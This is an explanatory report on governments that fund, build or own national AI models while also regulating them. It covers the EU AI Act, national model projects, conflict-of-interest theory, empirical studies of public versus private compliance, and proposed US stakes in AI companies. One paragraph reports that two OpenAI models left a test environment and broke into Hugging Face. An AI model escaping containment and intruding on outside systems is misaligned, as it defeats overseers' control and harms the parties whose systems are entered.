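# Governments as Both Developer and Regulator of National AI Models

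## How governments build, fund, test and regulate AI models

Many governments now pay for, build, part-own or buy advanced AI models while also writing and enforcing the law on AI. An AI model is a program that has learned from data to do a task. Most government-sponsored models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write, translate, summarise and answer questions.

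The European Union did all of this within seven weeks in 2026. On 19 June the European Commission, the EU's executive, chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an advanced model. The call was for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). On 16 July the Commission's translation department released its own language model, according to the language-industry news site Slator (2026). On 2 August the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the providers of such models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

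A frontier model is an AI model with general capabilities at or near the highest in the world at the time. A national model is a large AI model that a state funds, owns or builds and presents as the country's own. A developer is a body that trains a model or has it trained under its own name. A regulator is a public body that can make or enforce binding rules for AI. An evaluator tests models for dangerous capabilities or faults, and may or may not have the power to act on the results.

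### The roles a state can hold

A state can be a funder, shareholder, developer, customer, evaluator, rule-maker, enforcer or defendant in relation to a given model, and it often has several of these roles at once.

The EU has given a grant to OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 companies and research bodies that is building language models. According to its member AI Sweden, the group also has 10 million hours of processor time on European supercomputers. France became a shareholder in Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models, when its state investment bank, Bpifrance, invested in 2023. The Commission's translation department acted as a developer when it took one of Mistral's open models, which outsiders may download and modify, and trained it further on the EU's own translated documents. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) describes how Albania's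 National Agency for Information Society acted as a customer, inviting bids of up to about €2.6 million for AI to help bring EU law into Albanian law.

The EU AI Office, the arm of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, evaluates models with a testing unit of 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the EU's AI law in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the change. The AI Office began enforcement in practice on 24 August 2026, when it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In a 2020 case against the Dutch state, a court in The Hague found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to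 private life. SyRI was an older and simpler kind of software that combined government data to flag people as likely benefit cheats.

Governments often fund AI development by providing computers instead of money. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, counted eight government-owned or government-affiliated computers among the ten most powerful in the public ranking at the time. A government that allocates time on such machines decides which developers can train a large model.

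### Why states want their own models

Language is the reason governments give most often. Companies train language models largely on text from the web, where English dominates. In Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, Latvian makes up 0.09% of the data, Irish 0.07% and Maltese 0.03%, according to the European Commission's translation department. The 12 least-represented of the EU's 24 official languages together make up 2.4%.

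Singapore put about $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. The first version was far smaller and much weaker overall than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced public model, but Chavez reports that it was better at judging the emotional tone of Southeast Asian text. A small national model could therefore outperform a leading private one on a narrow local task, at least in 2023.

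Building a model for a local language can raise political issues. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese text. When a user asked about National Day, the model gave China's date, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. Training data from China probably made such mistakes more likely. In the same year Taiwan's government launched a separate $7.4 million model, TAIDE, partly to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to follow "core socialist values".

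Governments also fear losing access to foreign models. Australia's national science agency has suggested that a country might need its own if foreign ones became too expensive or inaccessible, or changed abruptly. However, national models bring only partial independence. TAIDE and the second version of SEA-LION both build on Llama, a family of open models from the American company Meta, and six of the seven national projects that Chavez tabulates used chips from Nvidia, another American company.

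Security is harder to document as a motive. Chavez found that very few governments mention defence or intelligence among their aims, but supposes that those aims exist in the background. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, gives them much more weight, arguing that when governments justify AI development on national-security grounds, they channel it through approved institutions whose staff hold security clearances, and civilian uses lose money and attention. A more everyday security motive is to keep sensitive data at home. A senior physician at a Swedish hospital group that was testing the country's GPT-SW3 model on medical records described the value of having complete control over the model.

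Some governments also build models to support industry. Singapore hopes that its models will attract engineers and investment, and Britain has backed a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million, intended to support both economic growth and national security, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026). Chavez adds that a country with its own model can join international talks on AI rules as a developer, with a direct stake in the outcome. This gives the country's negotiators an advantage, but it also means that they have a product to protect when they help shape the rules.

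Stanford HAI uses "AI sovereignty", the usual name for these policies, to describe both investment in homegrown models, as in Chile and Taiwan, and the building of regulatory oversight, as in France and Brazil. Brazil is doing both, as it has also set aside $200 million for a national language model, according to Bondarenko and colleagues. Stanford HAI warns that a country that pushes too hard for domestic capacity may fall behind the frontier and slow its own economic growth.

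### How national models compare with the frontier

As of December 2026, the strongest models come from private companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and most national models are well behind them. The European Commission's translation department built its model from Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral published in December 2023. Slator reports that the department's model beats the original Mixtral in every language tested on a set of EU institutional texts, but the original is weak by 2026 standards. OpenEuroLLM (2026) announced in March that it had met its first-year goals, but Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, one of its leading members, said the project still had trouble securing enough computing power for its final models.

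The state's double role matters even when its models are not at the frontier. These models can still summarise a case file wrongly, and someone dealing with a tax office or a public hospital usually cannot use a different provider. The Commission's model already powers eSummary, its service for summarising documents in many languages. Some governments also intend to reach the frontier. EUROPA's model is supposed to perform at that level, and the United States has the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to build AI for scientific research.

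Taking stakes in AI companies would be a quicker way for governments to become involved in developing models. In June 2026 President Donald Trump was exploring government stakes in American AI companies, according to Hale (2026) in *'It would make 'em rich'*. In July Moon (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrote in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. Either plan would create a conflict of interest at the companies with the most capable models, because the government's interest as an owner could distort judgements that ought to serve a primary duty such as public safety.

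### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which the Commission describes as the world's first comprehensive AI law, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk, banning a few, such as social scoring, and placing heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or assessing who may commit a crime. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. Most other AI faces no new obligations. Separate rules govern general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many systems. Their providers must document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control.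 The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists two exemptions that matter for state projects: research and development before release, and systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2025. Those for most high-risk uses will start only in December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

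The Act binds public bodies too. The official definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, allow a "provider" to be a public authority and use "AI Office" to mean the Commission acting in this field. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office handles enforcement for general-purpose models, national authorities handle most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU watchdog, handles the systems that EU institutions use. Under the transparency rules, a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, while an EU institution can be fined up to €750,000, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

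Article 3 puts the Data Protection Supervisor in charge of the institutions' AI *systems*, the Act's term for working applications, but does not mention their *models*. If the translation department's model counts as a general-purpose model on the market, then on the wording of the definitions the Commission is both its provider and its enforcer.

### Secrecy and testing

A security classification is a legal order to keep information secret. Officials classify a document or a whole project according to the damage that disclosure could do; the American levels are confidential, secret and top secret. Only people who have passed a background check and need the information for their work may see it, and leaking it can be a crime. Classifying an AI model can keep outside researchers, journalists and most courts from seeing its test results or training data, or from knowing that it exists. Classification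 does not by itself exempt a system from a law, but a regulator with full authority over a classified model may be unable to exercise that authority because none of its staff have the clearance to read the file. The AI Act restricts access more mildly, requiring public authorities to register high-risk systems for policing and migration in a closed part of the EU database that only supervisory authorities can open.

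Testing a model differs from regulating it, though one office may do both. An evaluator sets the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and records how far it gets, but the result does not oblige anyone to act. A regulator can require the developer to hand over documents, repair a fault or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot forbid a release. The EU's AI Office can both test and regulate. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Act lets the office demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

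Legal powers do not guarantee that a regulator knows what is happening. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

### Which governments hold which roles

The table shows only roles with a documented case, so a government may hold others. The EU's row is based on official pages from 2026. Most other rows use surveys and commentary from 2024 and 2025, and policies may have changed since.

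| Government | Documented roles | Examples | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Funder, developer, evaluator, rule-maker, enforcer | EUROPA project; translation department's model; AI Act and AI Office | European Commission, European Commission and European Commission, 2026 |
| France | Funder, shareholder | State-owned Jean Zay supercomputer; support for Mistral AI's 2023 financing | Chavez, 2024 |
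| Netherlands | Funder, defendant | About $15 million for the GPT-NL model; SyRI judgment of 2020 | Chavez, 2024, for the model |
| United Kingdom | Funder, evaluator | £500 million Sovereign AI Unit; AI Security Institute | Stanford HAI, 2026, for the funding |
| United States | Developer, rule-maker; shareholding under discussion | Genesis Mission; export rules for AI chips; proposed stakes in AI companies | Frazier, 2025, for the export rules; Hale, 2026, for the stakes |
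| China | Funder, rule-maker | Direct funding and preferential access to computing; content rules for chatbots | Frazier, 2025; Chavez, 2024 |
| Singapore | Funder, developer | SEA-LION models | Chavez, 2024; Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Funder, developer | Falcon models; $300 million foundation to support their use abroad | Chavez, 2024 |

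## What the conflict of interest is and what evidence there is for it

### Primary and secondary interests

Much of the writing on conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where a researcher may test a drug while taking money from its maker. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary interest. This definition draws on *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, an article by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993).

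The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as the welfare of patients. A secondary interest is something else that the person or institution stands to gain, such as money, promotion or favours for friends. Most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one. For an AI regulator, the primary interest is whatever it is legally required to protect, such as safety or privacy. A secondary interest might be the value of the state's shares in a developer or the reputation of the minister who launched a national model.

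By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. The committee had practical reasons for judging the situation instead of the person. Outsiders can rarely establish why an official made a decision, and seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive. Experts could judge the decision, but perhaps only after it had done harm. Many decisions are also close calls, which people will accept only if they trust whoever made them. Releasing an AI model with borderline test results would be such a decision.

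In *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes on engineering ethics, says a conflict of interest exists when someone who should exercise judgement on another's behalf has a connection or interest that makes them less likely to judge correctly. People who only appear to have a conflict can clear themselves by showing that they lack the interest, but a government that owns a model cannot show this. Philosophers still disagree over the details. In *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, Schwab (2019) revises Davis's account and considers a clear definition elusive.

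It is debatable whether a state's stake in its own model is a secondary interest, because supporting local languages or domestic industry is also a public purpose. If a law requires one ministry both to build up an AI industry and to protect people from AI, the ministry has what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties collide and neither automatically takes priority. "Conflict of interest" fits better when a body has a clear duty to protect the public and that duty does not include making the state's model succeed.

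### How it differs from capture, corruption and error

Suppose a government offers a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits. Tests show that it often gets disability payments wrong, but the AI regulator leaves it online. If the regulator answers to the minister who commissioned the chatbot, it had a conflict of interest even before the tests began.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates because of outside influence rather than ownership. That term would fit better if a private company had supplied the chatbot and the regulator's staff relied on the company for technical advice and hoped to work there later. If an official took a bribe to hide the test results, that would be corruption. A conflict of interest does not require any such deal and can affect entirely honest people.

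The regulator might also have misread the results, which would be incompetence. The Online Ethics Center, a resource on engineering ethics, notes that a competent engineer can still lack independence, because of pressures or loyalties that make her less likely to do the job properly. Training would help staff who misread test results, but it wouldn't remove pressure from their minister. Finally, a competent and independent regulator might decide that quick advice that is right most of the time is worth the errors. Critics who give the errors more weight disagree with it about policy.

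The Online Ethics Center accepts that some conflicts of interest are so minor and so hard to avoid that they aren't worth avoiding. One of its conditions for tolerating them is that the client or employer gives informed consent. A government's client is the public, so the government would at least have to disclose the conflict to the public, which is difficult if the model is classified.

### The argument that states go easy on their own models

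In 1977 James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked in an essay whether the government can regulate itself, and were pessimistic. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, turned this line of thought into a theory that they could test. For AI, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The state gains when its model succeeds.
2. Those who gain can influence those who judge the model.
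3. No outside body can punish the state as it can punish a firm.
4. Therefore, a state's model will face weaker rules, less inspection and lighter penalties than a private one.

A government with a successful model may save money on foreign services, please voters and gain standing in international talks. If it owns shares in an AI company, a strict safety ruling could also reduce their value. *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?*, a June 2026 opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, reports that Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge raised this concern about proposed US government stakes in AI companies.

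On the other hand, a state owner may have less pressure to make a profit, and so less reason to rush a release or save money on testing. Konisky and Teodoro agree that public agencies do not maximise profit, but argue that this can make it harder for them to follow the rules. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the head of a public one needs political support to raise the money. Public managers also have to balance regulations against other goals, such as affordable prices. A national AI project with a fixed grant would face a similar problem, because computing time spent on safety tests would be unavailable for training.

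**Influence over the regulator.** A minister in charge of both developer and regulator may be able to set the regulator's budget and choose its head. Influence can also be less direct. Konisky and Teodoro cite research suggesting that regulators see the managers of public agencies as fellow public servants, or depend on those agencies for essential services. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that ties to an interested party easily sway people's judgements. The study examined private judgements as well as public statements, so an official who clears a state model too readily may sincerely believe that it is safe.

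The most direct evidence on this premise comes from telephone regulation. Edwards and Waverman studied the regulated fees that new phone companies paid to connect to the established company's network in 15 EU countries between 1997 and 2003. The fees were higher where the state had a stake in the established company, which suggests that governments influenced regulation to favour their own firms. The effect was smaller where institutions protected the regulator's independence. The arrangement resembles that of a national AI model, with one government as both part-owner and rule-maker. However, these decisions were about prices, and a regulator might resist pressure more firmly when lives are at risk.

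Parts of a government also compete with one another, and a rival agency may be willing to expose a bad model. But an agency that loses to its rivals can sometimes get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation that generates electricity, resisted federal environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, and then obtained an exemption through legislation. Wilson and Rachal had argued that public agencies can often escape regulation this way with little difficulty because they have allies among legislators. Competition between agencies is a real check, but a government developer with such allies may be able to overcome it.

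A regulator can punish a private firm with a heavy fine and may be able to close it. Fining a public agency takes money from the public that the regulator is meant to serve, and closing one is seldom realistic. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the Navy out of business. They also cite evidence that American courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned violators. Under the EU's AI law, an EU institution that breaks the transparency rules also risks a far smaller fine than a company does.

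Unlike firms, governments have to face voters. *Not a Drop to Drink?* (Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) examined 168,823 American municipal water systems from 2010 to 2014. As local residents' education level rose, compliance improved faster in public systems than in private ones, which suggests that public managers respond to an attentive public. However, American water utilities have to publish a quality report every year, whereas few voters could interpret a language model's safety tests, and they will not see those tests if the model is classified.

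A government that owns a model and employs its engineers may also learn of a fault long before it would at a private company. This is an advantage if the news reaches the regulator and the regulator acts on it. Konisky and Teodoro's theory assumes that regulators know about every violation, and it still predicts that they will be more lenient with public agencies, because they have more to lose by punishing an agency and the agency is more likely to win on appeal.

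Some rules are weaker for government bodies than for private ones, and these differences are easier to find than differences in enforcement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists several from the United States. Public employees' pension funds are mostly exempt from the federal funding requirements for private ones, federal rules against false advertising do not apply to government bodies, and some practices that are illegal for companies under competition law are legal for states. Cato chose these examples to make a case against government, so they do not show how common such exemptions are. Testing whether regulators also enforce the same rules less strictly against public bodies requires data on many public and private bodies that do the same work.

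### The OECD's case for separation

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published guidelines on state-owned companies since 2005. The latest version, *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), calls for a clear separation between the state's role as an owner and its other roles, particularly regulation and policy-making. Under this arrangement, known as structural separation, different bodies with different superiors handle ownership, policy-making and regulation.

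The OECD's main reason is that a state with all three roles is both a major participant in the market and its arbitrator. It may favour its own company over private competitors, and it may confuse the company's goals with public policy goals. The OECD also warns of friction within government when a regulator takes action against a state-owned company. It wants states to deal with perceived conflicts as well as real ones, and to separate the ownership role from any public body that is a major customer or supplier of the company. A ministry that relied on a state-owned company's chatbot should therefore not also manage the state's shares in that company.

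Under other guidelines, states should not exempt their companies from laws that apply to private competitors, on paper or in practice, and people who believe a state-owned company has violated their rights should be able to challenge it in court without fear of retaliation. Politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not sit on its board. But Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince chairs HUMAIN, the country's state-owned AI company, according to Modern Diplomacy. The same article criticises Indonesia for giving Danantara, a state holding company that invests in data centres, some functions that used to belong to policy-makers.

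The guidelines are not binding, and the OECD acknowledges that countries vary considerably in how far they follow them. The guidelines are mainly about fair competition and apply to enterprises that sell goods or services, so they would cover a state-owned AI company. They generally would not cover a ministry that trained a model for its own officials, even though the ministry might have the same conflict of interest.

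### Konisky and Teodoro's test

Konisky and Teodoro looked for public and private bodies that do similar work under the same law, and found them under two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The EPA sets the standards under both, and state agencies do much of the daily enforcement.

The air data covered 3,102 power plants, 11% of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them public, from 2000 to 2011. The water data covered 4,277 utilities, 89% of them public, from 2010 to 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people, and together they supplied about 250 million. The records included nearly every facility of these kinds and every reported violation, so there was little risk of an unrepresentative sample.

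To isolate the effect of ownership, the two researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates the influence of one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form, their model of compliance was:

V = α + β₁G + β₂F + β₃P + β₄L + year effect + state effect + error

V is a facility's violations in a given year, and α is a constant. G is 1 for a public facility and 0 for a private one. F stands for other characteristics, such as the facility's size and local poverty and unemployment. P is regulatory actions against the facility in the previous year, and L is its violations in the previous year. If public facilities break the rules more often than similar private ones, β₁ will be positive. A second model used only facilities that had broken the rules and estimated how likely the regulator was to punish them.

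| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations, water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
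| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentage differences in violations are relative to low averages. Only about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised the probability by about one percentage point. A water utility averaged 0.15 health violations a year, such as too much of a contaminant, and 0.69 monitoring violations, such as missed samples or late reports. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better measure of management, because a utility may exceed a contaminant limit just because the river it draws from is polluted.

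The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on leniency. Only one of the three enforcement results was statistically significant, and the estimated difference in sanctions for air violations was close to zero. For water, a gap at least as large as the one found would appear by chance 18% of the time. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still counts because their data cover almost the whole population. But they also explain that significance in such data measures how well a pattern stands out from random variation, and the water result does not stand out clearly.

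The result for violations also has limits. When the researchers included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. The researchers suggest this group was too varied for a fair comparison. Public hospitals and utilities may also take on harder work as providers of last resort, which local income statistics can only partly correct for. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky cautioned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study.

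The study's biggest limitation for AI is that it mostly measured how one government treats another, not how a government treats its own property. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and most of the water utilities, while the regulators were state and federal agencies. A national government that regulates its own model has a more direct conflict, so the effect might be larger, but these data cannot confirm it. The study also did not observe the regulators' motives. Sympathy for another government, fear of losing an appeal and reluctance to fine taxpayers could each produce the same results.

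### Studies with different results

Research on American drinking water has not settled whether public ownership leads to more violations. Konisky and Teodoro found one earlier statistical comparison, from 2008. It concluded that ownership made little difference, but they argue that its results show several differences. A 2018 study of 17,900 community water systems linked private ownership to higher compliance, according to *Is your facility's drinking water safe?*, an FMLink trade article that also quotes the head of a water industry association.

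Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used a much larger dataset of more than 300,000 water systems from 1988 to 2017. Public systems exceeded contaminant limits and broke water treatment rules more often than private ones, but they had fewer monitoring and reporting violations, the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro had found. Most of the systems were small, and many belonged to businesses such as petrol stations and restaurants, but the results were the same for community water systems alone.

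The researchers suspect that some private operators skip tests to avoid discovering problems that would be expensive to fix. Many private systems that missed a required sample never submitted it later. If the researchers are right, private water may look cleaner in the records than it is, and they do not believe their results show that public water is less safe. This supports the view that a public owner has less reason to hide faults. It also means that counts of recorded violations can be misleading when the regulated body does its own testing, as AI developers often do.

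A study of water pollution gives the strongest reason to doubt that regulators always go easy on public bodies. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises work by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson on 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six US states, from 1997 to 2016. Municipal sewage plants faced enforcement more often than private facilities. They also exceeded pollution limits more often, so regulators may not have treated each violation more harshly, but the finding is hard to reconcile with general leniency. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, received less attention than private ones, but they also exceeded the limits less often.

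Earnhart and Jacobson also found that government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private ones showed no measurable change. Public managers may care about a reprimand even when a fine would not hurt them personally. The third premise of the argument is therefore too strong if it means that punishment cannot work on public bodies, though a regulator must be willing to punish them.

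## How grants, shares and full ownership change the conflict

Konisky and Teodoro compared facilities that were either public or private, but many governments' ties to AI developers fall somewhere in between. A government might give a developer a grant, promise to buy its model or own a tenth of its shares. How strongly it is tempted to go easy on the developer depends partly on what it would lose if a rule delayed the model, made it more expensive or took it off the market.

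### From research grants to direct operation

The table runs roughly from the weakest interest to the strongest.

| Form of interest | What the state loses if a rule stops the model | Control over the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Little further money; some prestige | Conditions of the grant |
| Free computing | Machine time already used | Can withdraw access |
| Purchase commitment | A service its offices may rely on, and any advance payment | Terms of the contract |
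| Minority share | Part of the fall in the company's value | Votes, sometimes a board seat |
| Special voting share | Little money; a means of influence | Veto over certain decisions |
| Majority ownership | Most of the fall in value, and perhaps the cost of a rescue | Chooses the board |
| Direct operation | The whole cost, and the service itself | Complete |

A government cannot recover a grant that the developer has already spent, so regulating the developer strictly costs the government little more. If a rule blocked the release of OpenEuroLLM's models, the EU would be embarrassed but would not lose money on shares. Free computing time is similar, except that the government can give any unused time to someone else.

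A government that buys a model can come to depend on it, which gives it a reason to regulate the developer leniently even if it owns no part of the company. That reason is stronger when switching suppliers is harder. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump ordered US federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without certain safeguards. A government with only one usable supplier would find such an order much harder to give.

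Replacing a grant with a share gives the government a financial interest in the company's profits, as happened with the chipmaker Intel. The Biden administration had awarded Intel a grant, and the Trump administration demanded about 10% of the company in its place. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid. Under the original grant, a rule that hurt Intel's profits would not have reduced the value of any federal asset. Now such a rule would reduce a gain that the White House has called a "direct windfall for American taxpayers".

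Shares can also be hard to give up. Harder (2026), in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, reports that Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman, said he had no idea how a future president could unwind the Intel stake without crashing the stock. A large shareholding may outlast the government that acquired it, whereas a grant usually has an end date.

Special voting shares can give a state a lot of control for very little money, so they do not fit neatly on a single scale from grants to full ownership. China's "special management shares" are often about 1% of a company but can come with a board seat. A state with a small stake and a veto may lose little when a rule hurts the company's profits, but it may share the blame for a dangerous model that it could have blocked, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about the model's faults.

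The conflict also depends on which state holds the shares. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, but American regulators have much more power over OpenAI than Emirati ones do.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety rule would cost an AI company $20 billion in pre-tax profit and prevent $6 billion in public harm that officials take into account. The official deciding whether to enforce the rule compares that $6 billion only with the treasury's loss.

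The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, so the treasury would lose $4.2 billion in tax even if it owned no shares. The remaining $15.8 billion would come out of the company's after-tax profit, and the state would bear a part of this in proportion to its shareholding. The treasury's total loss is therefore:

L = tC + s(1 − t)C

L is the treasury's loss, C is the cost to the company before tax, t is the tax rate and s is the state's share of the company.

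| State's share | Lost tax ($ billion) | Loss on shares ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Does the official enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | Yes |
| 5% | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 4.2 | 7.9 | 12.1 | No |
| 100% | 4.2 | 15.8 | 20.0 | No |

If H is the harm that the official weighs, the official stops enforcing the rule once the state's share exceeds (H − tC) / ((1 − t)C). Here that threshold is 1.8 / 15.8, or about 11%. A stake the size of the US government's in Intel would fall just short of it.

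A state's share changes the official's decision only when the harm falls within a certain range. This official would not enforce the rule if the harm were below $4.2 billion, even if the state held no shares, and would enforce it if the harm were above $20 billion, even if the state owned the company outright. A 5% share changes the decision only when the harm is between $4.2 billion and $5 billion, while a 50% share extends that range to $12.1 billion.

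At face value, a rule that costs $20 billion and prevents $6 billion of harm is a bad rule, and an official is right to drop it. The conflict is damaging when officials undercount the harm. Suppose the rule would really prevent $30 billion of harm, but officials count only $6 billion because most of the harm would fall on foreigners or on people decades from now. Society as a whole would be better off with the rule, but an official whose government owned more than 11% of the company would drop it. An official who counted the full $30 billion would enforce it whatever the state's share. State ownership is therefore most worrying for harms that officials already tend to neglect, which might include unlikely catastrophes.

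### Taxation as a silent stake

A defender of state shareholdings could point out that the treasury in the example loses $4.2 billion even if it owns no shares, and that a 5% share adds only $0.8 billion to the loss. Every government that taxes profits has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, and few people think this makes regulation impossible. The defender could argue that a small shareholding should be no different.

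A tax on profits applies to every company, so it gives a government an interest in the profits of business in general, but owning shares in one company gives it a reason to favour that company over its competitors. If half of the lost profit in the example went to rivals that pay the same tax, the treasury would lose only $2.1 billion in tax, while its loss on the shares would stay the same.

A company that makes no profit pays no tax on profits, so the state's silent stake may be small for now. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies, has acknowledged that many are unprofitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If the company in the example paid no tax, the official would enforce the rule as long as the state's share was below 30%, and all of the treasury's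 loss would come from its shareholding.

Share prices also react before a rule exists. In early November 2026, technology shares fell sharply, partly because investors feared that a new Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). A government with large AI shareholdings would have had a visible loss to explain before Congress passed anything. Tax revenue responds more slowly, and changes in it are very hard to trace to a particular rule.

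The example leaves out factors that would worsen the conflict, such as prestige, dependence on the model and the votes that come with shares. It also treats the cost as a single sum, although a lasting rule could reduce profits for many years. But an AI disaster could ruin a company, so a state that owned shares would have a financial reason to prevent one. Most importantly, the example assumes that the official cares about the treasury's losses, and a real regulator might not. The OECD's principle of separating ownership from regulation is meant to keep those losses from influencing the people who enforce the rules.

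### The American debate over stakes in AI companies

Sam Altman first suggested a public stake in OpenAI to the Trump administration in early 2025, Tech Times reports. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. By June, the two sides were discussing a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to the government.

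On 5 June Trump told reporters about ideas in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026), citing the news site NOTUS, reports that the administration had held similar conversations with several other leading AI companies. Tech Times reports that Anthropic was not in talks.

Talks about 5% stakes were at an early stage when the Financial Times reported the idea in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 5% stake in the company would have been worth about $43 billion.

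*FT: OpenAI bietet Trump-Regierung 5-Prozent-Beteiligung an* (Weiß, 2026) quotes the Financial Times describing the offer as an attempt to clear political obstacles by giving the administration a financial interest. If so, the conflict of interest would be part of what OpenAI hoped to gain. This would not be a bribe, because the shares would belong to the public and not to individual officials, but OpenAI would still be giving a valuable asset to the government that decides how strictly to regulate it.

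On 18 June, Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The shares would go into a fund with an estimated value of $7 trillion, according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Each year, 5% of the fund's value would pay for services and direct payments, starting at more than $1,000 per person.

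Sanders sees ownership as a way to control AI as well as to share its profits. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one seat would go to an expert in AI safety and others to people representing labour, privacy and public safety. No party could hold more than four seats. With half of a company's votes, the commission could refuse a dangerous release without waiting for Congress to pass a safety law.

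The commission would have to promote both public safety and "financial solvency". These goals could clash, creating what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation. According to the summary, commissioners would have to meet strict conflict-of-interest standards, but such standards usually cover personal investments and would not remove a conflict created by the bill itself.

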